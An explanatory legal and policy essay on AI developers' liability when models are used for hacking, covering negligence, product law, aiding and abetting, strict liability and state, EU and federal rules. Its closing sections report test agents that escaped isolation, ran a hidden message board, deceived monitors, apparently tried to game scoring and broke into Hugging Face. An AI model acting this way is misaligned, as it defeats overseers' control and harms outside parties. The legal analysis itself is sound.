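Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company must take reasonable care not to harm the person or property of anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The web shop can therefore sue the developer even if it was never a customer. But judges sometimes decide, for policy reasons, that no duty exists in a whole class of cases. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to find out whether their customers hold valid licences. A ruling like that would end the shop's lawsuit before a jury heard anything about safeguards. Ramakrishnan thinks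 a complete exemption for AI developers would be indefensible, but he accepts that judges may need to limit the duty.

A developer breaches its duty when it falls below the standard of care, the level of precaution that courts expect of a reasonable company in its position. Most disputes about the quality of safeguards would be about breach.

To prove causation, the shop must show that the theft probably would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Showing that the model helped the thief is not enough. In the earlier example, a monitor flagged the thief's account at 01:50 and the customer list left the shop's server at 02:14. Even if a reasonable developer would have had someone reviewing flags overnight, the shop must show that the reviewer would probably have cut off the thief within those 24 minutes.

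"Probably" normally means a chance of more than 50%. In the invented example of refused attackers, better safeguards would have had about a 35% chance of preventing a given break-in, after accounting for the other models the attackers might have used. Under the ordinary rule, the victim would therefore recover nothing, even though those safeguards would have prevented about a third of such break-ins.

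Courts relax this rule when it would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. Ramakrishnan describes *Zuchowicz v. United States*, in which a federal appeals judge reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In another case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay full damages. A hacking victim who has strong evidence of carelessness but weak evidence of causation therefore has some chance of reaching a jury. The chance would be smaller if the developer's logs showed that the thief was already running a competitor's agent on the same job.

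The developer of an open-weight model has no logs, and the victim may never find out which model the thief used. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets that incentive, because a jury can find that releasing the weights was itself careless.

The last requirement may be the hardest for hacking victims to meet. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and allows claims for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Courts plainly recognise the injury of a patient harmed when ransomware shuts down a hospital's equipment, but a web shop whose customers leave after a data theft may have lost only money. Many of the attackers in Anthropic's reports stole data, so their victims could lose in court before anyone examined the safeguards.

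Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty to financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. His examples are malfunctions, such as an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. The same reasoning might cover an agent that breaks into a database on a thief's instructions, but it would be harder to apply to a model that only explains a security flaw.

### Putting a price on a precaution

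Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. If the precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, P is the amount by which the probability falls.

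Suppose extra monitoring would cost a developer $4 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $300 million loss from 5% to 3%. The monitoring would prevent an average of $6 million in losses a year (0.02 × $300 million). That is more than it costs, so a developer that goes without it is negligent under Hand's test. The calculation includes the losses of everyone the monitoring would protect, so a shop that lost only $200,000 can still rely on the full $6 million.

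Red-team results would help to establish P. Suppose testers run 200 realistic hacking jobs, and 50 end in a completed theft under the existing safeguards but only 30 do with the extra monitoring. If the chance of a major loss falls by the same 40%, it drops from 5% to 3%. The testers measured only the 40% reduction, so the 5% starting risk has to come from incident records or expert judgment, and that estimate can change the result. If the starting risk were 3%, the monitoring would reduce the expected loss by $3.6 million, and the developer could reasonably decline to pay for it.

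The test is also fairly small, so sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about $1 million to $11 million for the true saving. A scientist might want more data before reaching a conclusion, but a plaintiff in a civil case only has to show that the saving was probably more than $4 million.

False refusals count towards the burden, B. If the monitoring also interrupts 20,000 legitimate security jobs a year, at an average cost of $150 each, it adds $3 million to B. The total is then $7 million, and the developer was right not to adopt the monitoring. If each interruption costs $50, the total is $5 million and the developer loses. Ramakrishnan considers courts' ability to weigh benefits to people other than the developer a strength of negligence law. A developer that wants to use this defence should measure, before anyone sues, how much its refusals cost security workers.

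The plaintiff chooses which missing precaution to argue about, and will look for one that would have been a small burden on the developer. After an attack with a stolen key, the plaintiff might argue that keys should have expired after a week. After a bypass like the one in GPT-5.5, the argument might be that the developer should have let the UK AI Security Institute retest the repair before launch. Either argument would be easier to make than one about exactly how strong a filter should have been.

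Jurors may never see Hand's formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful to judges, lawyers and expert witnesses, partly because using it requires them to state their assumptions. P should be the probability of harm that a careful developer would have estimated before the attack. Hindsight bias can make that harm seem more likely to anyone who knows the attack happened, including jurors.

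Test reports can also hurt the developer that commissioned them. The developer can cite thorough testing as evidence of care, but a report may also show that it knew about the weakness, which can expose it to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. Ramakrishnan worries that this discourages companies from investigating risks. A developer that did no testing would struggle to explain why it thought its safeguards were adequate, so the greater danger is probably that developers will commission vague reports rather than none.

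English law has treated the cost of precautions differently from American law. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a ball hit a woman outside a cricket ground, and the House of Lords found for the club because the chance of such an injury was small. But Lord Reid added that if cricket can't be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there. On that view, a developer whose model created a substantial risk couldn't defend itself by showing that monitoring would have cost $7 million. Later English judges have been more willing to weigh costs and social benefits, so the difference from American law is smaller than Lord Reid's remark suggests.

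### When every company does the same thing

A developer whose safeguards were as good as everyone else's could still be found at fault. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply them, but Judge Learned Hand's court still found the tugs' owner at fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the decision compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo, and draws the general lesson that courts look for reasonable practice, which may be better than common practice.

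Industry custom helps plaintiffs more than defendants. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers review serious flags within an hour, a developer that takes until morning will have trouble justifying the delay. But following custom doesn't rule out negligence, so the delay may be negligent even if every developer takes that long.

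In FAR.AI's tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks that often succeeded against Grok 4.5. These results could help a plaintiff show that competitors were already using better protection. They would be weaker evidence against a small developer that couldn't afford the same protection, although a company that can't afford adequate safeguards may have to offer a less dangerous product.

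With so few leading developers, it can also be hard to say what the industry's custom is. Written standards can partly make up for this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Kierans and colleagues argue that the framework may already have legal effect, because a court can use it to decide what reasonable practice is.

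NIST's framework deals mainly with how an organisation should identify, measure and manage its risks. It doesn't specify how many hours a filter must withstand an expert trying to bypass it. It would therefore be most useful against a developer that never considered a risk, or that can't explain why it accepted one. Kierans and colleagues want the next version to require companies to document and justify their trade-offs between risks. A judge could then look at the developer's own estimates of B, P and L instead of figures lawyers reconstructed after the attack.

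If a developer violates a statute meant to prevent the harm in question, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. But complying with the statute usually doesn't guarantee that the developer will win.

### When the criminal's choice lets the developer off

The developer's most obvious defence is that the hacker chose to commit the crime. Lawyers call such a choice an intervening cause, and it can break the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the victim's loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which a third party's misuse has this effect only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it.

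Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime doesn't excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A storage company that leaves its gate unlocked overnight, for example, can hardly use a theft as its defence. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court similarly recognised that those who hold anthrax have a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Kierans and colleagues write that nuclear plant operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the plant's security was inadequate, and think the same principle should apply to AI companies.

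These comparisons work best when a criminal steals a model's parameters or a customer's key. They are weaker when he signs up for an ordinary account. A laboratory isn't supposed to hand anthrax to strangers, whereas developers make their living by giving strangers access to models. (No criminal intervenes at all when a developer's own agents attack someone, as in the suit over the Hugging Face break-in that Lotz (2026) describes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.)

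Developers would find it difficult to argue that hacking with their models was unforeseeable. OpenAI's list of threats includes it, and Anthropic has warned about it publicly since 2025. Publishing such warnings may increase a company's legal risk, but the company would know about the threat either way, and its internal records could show that it knew.

But foreseeability can't be enough for liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and steals somebody's cryptocurrency. The developer could have foreseen that a few students would turn to crime, but it seems wrong to hold the developer liable for teaching them. He takes the same view of a model that helps a criminal distribute malware by making it more efficient to send email.

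Writing a working exploit for a particular web shop differs from teaching someone to program because the help is specific to the crime, and a safeguard can target it without preventing anyone from learning to program. Finding the shop's security flaw falls somewhere between the two. Judges would have to decide which kinds of help are close enough to the crime for a jury to consider, and they may disagree. States have already reached different results on gun makers' liability for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues think the same could happen with AI. One victim of a hacking campaign could then take the developer to trial while another could not, only because they are in different states.

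### A safer design

Victims can also claim that the model was a defective product. Courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, but a federal trial court in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that an AI chatbot does. A common way to prove a design defective is to show that the manufacturer could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative. In a misuse case, the alternative would usually be a better safeguard.

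California's jury instruction on design defects is more favourable to victims than ordinary negligence law. The plaintiff must show that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had. These are much the same considerations as in Hand's formula, but the developer, which has the logs and test results, must supply the proof.

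The plaintiff still needs a specific and realistic alternative, and "a better filter" is too vague. The low running cost of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers would help the plaintiff argue that effective filtering needn't be expensive, but only if a similar filter would have caught the attack in question. Anthropic tested them on questions about weapons, and a filter for those wouldn't stop ransomware. The date also matters, because the instruction concerns what was feasible when the defendant made the product. A hosted model changes after release, so the parties may disagree about which version to judge.

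Ramakrishnan thinks product law fits some AI cases badly because it focuses jurors on the finished product. The model's design may be fine even if an employee ignored an alarm or the company gave a powerful model to a customer who plainly couldn't be trusted with it. Product law also covers only products sold or distributed commercially, so it wouldn't apply if an outsider stole an unreleased model, and probably wouldn't apply if a developer published an open-weight model without a commercial motive. Negligence covers all of these cases, and in many states a victim can bring both kinds of claim together.

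### Helping a criminal, or failing to stop one

Some victims may also accuse the developer of aiding and abetting the crime, which requires more than carelessness. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that they had knowingly let the terrorist group ISIS use their platforms to recruit and raise money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and the companies had treated ISIS much as they treated everyone else. The Court called their failure to remove ISIS supporters mostly "passive nonfeasance".

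Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied similar reasoning to guns. Mexico accused seven American manufacturers of failing to take reasonable care to keep their guns from traffickers. A federal statute bars most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico had to argue that the companies had aided illegal sales. The Court found that Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged this, because knowing that some unidentified dealers break the law amounted to indifference, and failing to control them was an omission rather than assistance.

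In both decisions the Court contrasted the facts with those of *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). In that case, a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. A typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this doctor was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy also offered him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and continued after warnings from law enforcement.

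A developer with a weak filter or alerts that nobody reads seems much more like Twitter than like the pharmacy. The AI equivalent of the pharmacy would be a company that learns from the police that a customer is running a ransomware business, then offers that customer a bulk discount and higher usage limits. Monitoring is less risky for developers than they might think, because learning of misuse wouldn't by itself make them accomplices. What they do after learning of it could still matter in a negligence case.

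The comparison with Twitter is imperfect. The Court stressed that the platforms did little more than transmit information, whereas a model can help much more actively by writing the exploit and running it. But aiding and abetting also depends on what the company knew and intended, and its employees usually don't know what the model is writing for a particular customer. Neither decision resolves the harder question of whether a company "knows" what only its automated monitor has detected.

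A more recent Supreme Court ruling, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (March 2026), also favours companies that sell general-purpose services. The case concerned an internet provider whose customers pirated music. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, either by inducing it or by offering a service tailored to it. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, adds that knowing about the misuse isn't enough, and that a service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Claude and ChatGPT clearly have such uses, unlike a model trained and sold for writing ransomware.

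*Cox* is a copyright decision, so it doesn't directly govern hacking claims. But Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* notes that Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, based her analysis on the common law of aiding and abetting and cited both earlier cases. She also worried that the majority's rule could leave copyright owners little recourse against large-scale infringement.

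Victims of hacking can still sue AI developers for ordinary negligence, which Mexico could not do in the gun case. That matters for safety as well as compensation. *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on that decision, observes that companies have no incentive to reduce harm to others if the harmful activity is profitable. A developer that could be sued only for deliberately helping criminals would have little financial reason to improve a weak filter.

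### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that releasing a very capable model could conceivably qualify, since few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts are reluctant to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous, and they rarely hold manufacturers strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left their control.

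An English judge gave the basic argument for strict liability in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). He reasoned that someone who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the profits can't cover the damage, the machine shouldn't be in use. The argument is appealing when testers keep finding universal jailbreaks in models on sale. A developer may have taken every reasonable precaution, but the victim of a crime committed using the next jailbreak has done nothing wrong either, and the developer earns money from the model.

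The law professor Gabriel Weil also objects that courts in negligence cases examine whether the developer took proper precautions, when the real mistake may have been releasing the model at all. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find the release itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

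That answer works for a model with no beneficial use, but few models fit that description. Most of the models in recent hacking cases also helped many honest programmers and defenders. A jury could still find that the risks of releasing such a model outweighed its benefits, but it would have to make a very broad judgment on little evidence. Weil's argument is therefore still partly persuasive for models that are both very useful and hard to protect.

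Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns misuse. Many of a model's benefits go to people who don't pay the developer for them, while strict liability would make the developer pay for all the harm. Suppose a model's ability to find software flaws earns its developer $10 million a year and gives other people another $50 million in benefits. Despite the developer's reasonable safeguards, criminals use it to do $20 million of damage. Society gains $40 million overall, but a strictly liable developer loses $10 million and would switch the ability off. Under negligence law, the developer wouldn't be liable because it had taken reasonable care, so it would keep the ability on and the victims would bear the $20 million.

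Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would solve this by subsidizing the wider benefits. In the example, any subsidy of more than $10 million would make the ability worth keeping. But Ramakrishnan notes that a general grant wouldn't work, because the developer could accept it and still switch off whatever exposed it to lawsuits. The government would have to work out a separate subsidy for each useful but risky ability, which seems unrealistic for a technology with so many uses.

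A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to especially dangerous abilities. Most people would include the ability to attack a power grid without human help. It's less clear whether to include the ability to find flaws in complicated software, or in simple software. Ramakrishnan argues that any sensible line would depend on the risks and benefits of each ability, which courts already consider in negligence cases.

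He also argues from bankruptcy. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once damages exceed its assets, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of harm. The chance of this harm is 2% without a safety programme, and three programmes would reduce it by different amounts. The last two columns below add what each programme would cost a strictly liable developer.

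| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected loss of the developer's assets | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so it easily passes Hand's test. But a strictly liable developer would choose the basic programme because it is the cheapest for the company. Negligence law can do better if courts require the advanced programme. A developer that adopts it then pays $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, which is cheaper than adopting the basic programme and risking everything it has.

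Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive programme, but on his figures the incentive is too small. If courts require the comprehensive programme, complying costs $200 million, while the basic programme and the risk of bankruptcy together cost $60 million. A purely self-interested company would take the risk. Under either rule, a company can't lose more money than it has, which is one reason both he and van der Merwe and colleagues want regulation as well. Most hacking losses are far smaller than those that would bankrupt a developer, so this problem matters much less for them.

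For ordinary hacking cases, negligence seems the better basis for liability, because so much of the help models give is useful to defenders. Its main weakness is that victims must prove carelessness with evidence the developer holds. As a partial remedy, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer negligence from a model's behaviour alone when that behaviour is clearly flawed. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had taken reasonable care.

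He designed this rule mainly for malfunctions, and courts would have to decide which bypasses it covers. An agent that breaks into a company because its user typed one false sentence about having permission would be a good candidate. A jailbreak that took specialists several hours to develop would not, since even careful developers have failed to prevent those. If courts limited the rule this way, victims of the crudest bypasses could get their case to a jury without first obtaining the developer's records, and a careful developer could still win.

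The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in a similar way. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues report that the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Claims in Europe therefore depend mainly on each country's negligence law and on the EU's revised rules for defective products, which cover software.

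## Statutes, regulators and the lawsuits over AI safeguards

Negligence law leaves a jury to decide, after a crime, what a careful developer would have done beforehand. Lawmakers could settle that in advance by specifying how well safeguards must work. California and New York have instead required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The European Union goes further and requires them to reduce the most serious risks, but lets them propose how much reduction is enough.

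### California's published plans

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies and how it reviews them before release.

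SB 53 doesn't specify how strong safeguards have to be, so a developer with a vague framework is much less likely to break the law than one with a specific framework. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement is hard to prove false.

Most of the crimes in recent hacking cases would fall outside the law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading human control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A thief who uses an agent to steal $200,000 from a web shop falls far below the damage threshold. Even a billion-dollar hack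 might not count if a person approved each stage, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 did.

A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but it doesn't have to hire any. Lawmakers removed a requirement in an earlier draft for yearly independent audits from 2030. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the bill and that it lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

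Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is also narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, and death or injury caused by stolen model parameters or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which Wiener calls a mistake. The break-in injured nobody, so most of the definition doesn't apply. The deception category might fit agents that hid their messages from OpenAI, but only if their conduct also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

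OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the break-in it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Much also depends on how officials use the existing text. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

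### New York's lost prohibition

New York's RAISE Act nearly set a real minimum standard for safeguards. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have had to judge the safeguards themselves, much as in a negligence case, but the state could have sued before anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

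New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and set higher fines for repeated violations. A dedicated office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the largest developers, which may matter more than the fines if the office hires people who can tell a good safety framework from a bad one. Illinois has now passed a law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

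### Europe's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, and must assess and mitigate the risks. A provider could therefore publish a plan, follow it, and still break the law if the plan left too much risk in place, but the Act has no measure of how much risk is too much.

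A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter covers four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "cyber offence", meaning large-scale hacking. For each risk, the company defines measurable levels, decides which are acceptable, and goes ahead only if the model stays within the acceptable levels, allowing for a safety margin.

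The code also requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning (further training by users). This is the closest any of these rules comes to specifying how strong safeguards must be. "Sufficiently" is no more precise here than in OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. But OpenAI's leadership decides whether OpenAI has met its own framework, whereas the Commission can reject a company's reasoning, demand better safeguards and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn.

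OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the UK AI Security Institute could check the fix for a universal jailbreak. A law like SB 53 mainly requires OpenAI to disclose the outside testing and follow its framework, whereas under the code a regulator could ask what evidence OpenAI had that the released version was robust.

The code calls for independent outside evaluators to test a model for systemic risk. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched properly and found nobody qualified. Signatories also agree to give outside researchers access after release and not to retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, which is part of what Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wanted from a safe harbour.

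| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| What safeguards must achieve | What the developer's plan promises | What the developer's plan promises | Acceptable systemic risk, as argued by the developer and reviewed by the Commission |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose it | Disclose it | Expected, with exceptions |
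| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California's fine may be less than a developer saves by breaking a commitment. If a developer's framework promises monitoring that costs $4 million a year and the developer quietly drops it, the fine for one violation is at most $1 million. The maximum fine would exceed the savings if a court counted every unmonitored week as a separate violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations.

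### Bills before Congress

No federal statute sets a standard for safeguards on these models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

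Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add the regulator and its powers but no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, whereas companies now release first and defend the decision afterwards. The regulator would need some idea of what counts as adequate before approving anything. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

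The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help someone whom an agent attacks unprompted. It would probably help the web shop less, because an agent that follows a thief's orders to break in is doing what its user intended. The dispute could then depend on whose intentions count.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The lawsuits that come closest to testing these standards arose from AI agents' unprompted behaviour during an internal test, not from a criminal's misuse of a released product. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating how well experimental models could hack, and tried to keep the agents off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney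 General's Office, blurs the distinction between an internal test and a released product by describing an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident didn't affect customer data. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers.

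Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a public interest group's complaint, which sets out a longer history and draws largely on OpenAI's and METR's reports. The agents allegedly reached the internet by 26 May through Artifactory, an internal software tool that they had turned into their message board. They took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI shut down the compromised copy on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents soon had a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face followed on 10 and 11 July.

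On those dates, 45 days passed between the first escape and the attack. How bad that looks depends on when someone at OpenAI understood what was happening, and the plaintiffs' accounts differ on this. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. A later complaint by other groups alleges that OpenAI did not discover the break-in until days after it happened. Both could be true if OpenAI saw the earlier trouble but failed to watch the agents closely after restarting the tests.

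OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that block risky hacking on its products, and the plaintiffs all emphasize this. This alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since tests of hacking ability often have to run without them. But a developer that removes one safeguard for a test has to rely more on the others, in this case isolation and monitoring. The most important allegation is that OpenAI restarted the tests after two days, even though it had just seen the isolation fail.

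### Does Europe's law cover a test?

The Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office wrote to the companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Anthropic is included because one of its Claude models also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

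*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It had made no finding against either company.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside, even though they attacked somebody else's servers. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though in October lawyers questioned whether the Act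 extends that far.

Neither company could use this exemption in an ordinary misuse case. If a criminal uses a model on sale in Europe to hack a hospital, the provider's duties apply as long as the danger is large enough to count as systemic.

### Borrowing a hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, filed the first of three California suits on 29 September. All three rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law, so a plaintiff can base a claim on almost any statute. LASST based its claim on California's computer crime law, which makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without permission or cause someone else to do so.

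California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes part of an obvious defence for OpenAI, that the agents did the hacking and the company didn't. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including knowledge. As Lotz reports, it alleges both that the agents acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. Courts have little experience of attributing an AI agent's "knowledge" to the company that runs it. If LASST has to show that OpenAI's staff knew, the dates in May and June become central.

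LASST also has to show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public, which may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let an association sue after its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The court required that the work serve the association's existing mission and not be preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that explaining a hack to regulators is work a group like LASST does anyway.

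Hugging Face, the direct victim, isn't a party. LASST wants an injunction (a court order) forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents. It seeks no damages. The injunction would largely repeat existing law, but a judge could punish a breach as contempt of court. It wouldn't establish how OpenAI must isolate a test. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the break-in was serious but the suit is "completely without merit". The suit's claims remain allegations.

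### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint mainly alleges that OpenAI's conduct did not match its statements, but it also alleges unlawful and unfair practices. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive because the company was developing models that ignored instructions, tried to deceive their monitors and attacked outsiders.

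Bonta says OpenAI lacked secure isolation, proper monitoring and, in its research, the protections it puts on its products. He alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

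OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also cites its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, stronger safeguards and a new system for disclosing such incidents. The argument that other laboratories have the same problem would help more against a claim of carelessness than one of deception, and even in a negligence case common practice isn't a complete defence. If a company falsely tells the public that its tests are secure, the statement is still false when competitors' tests are insecure too. OpenAI has a better argument if its statements concerned products on sale, since a promise that ChatGPT has strong filters can be true even if a research model runs without them.

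The figures of 80 and 27 may differ because OpenAI applied a stricter definition to the incidents it published than to those it gave investigators. That would not be deceptive, but only if its public statement made the definition clear.

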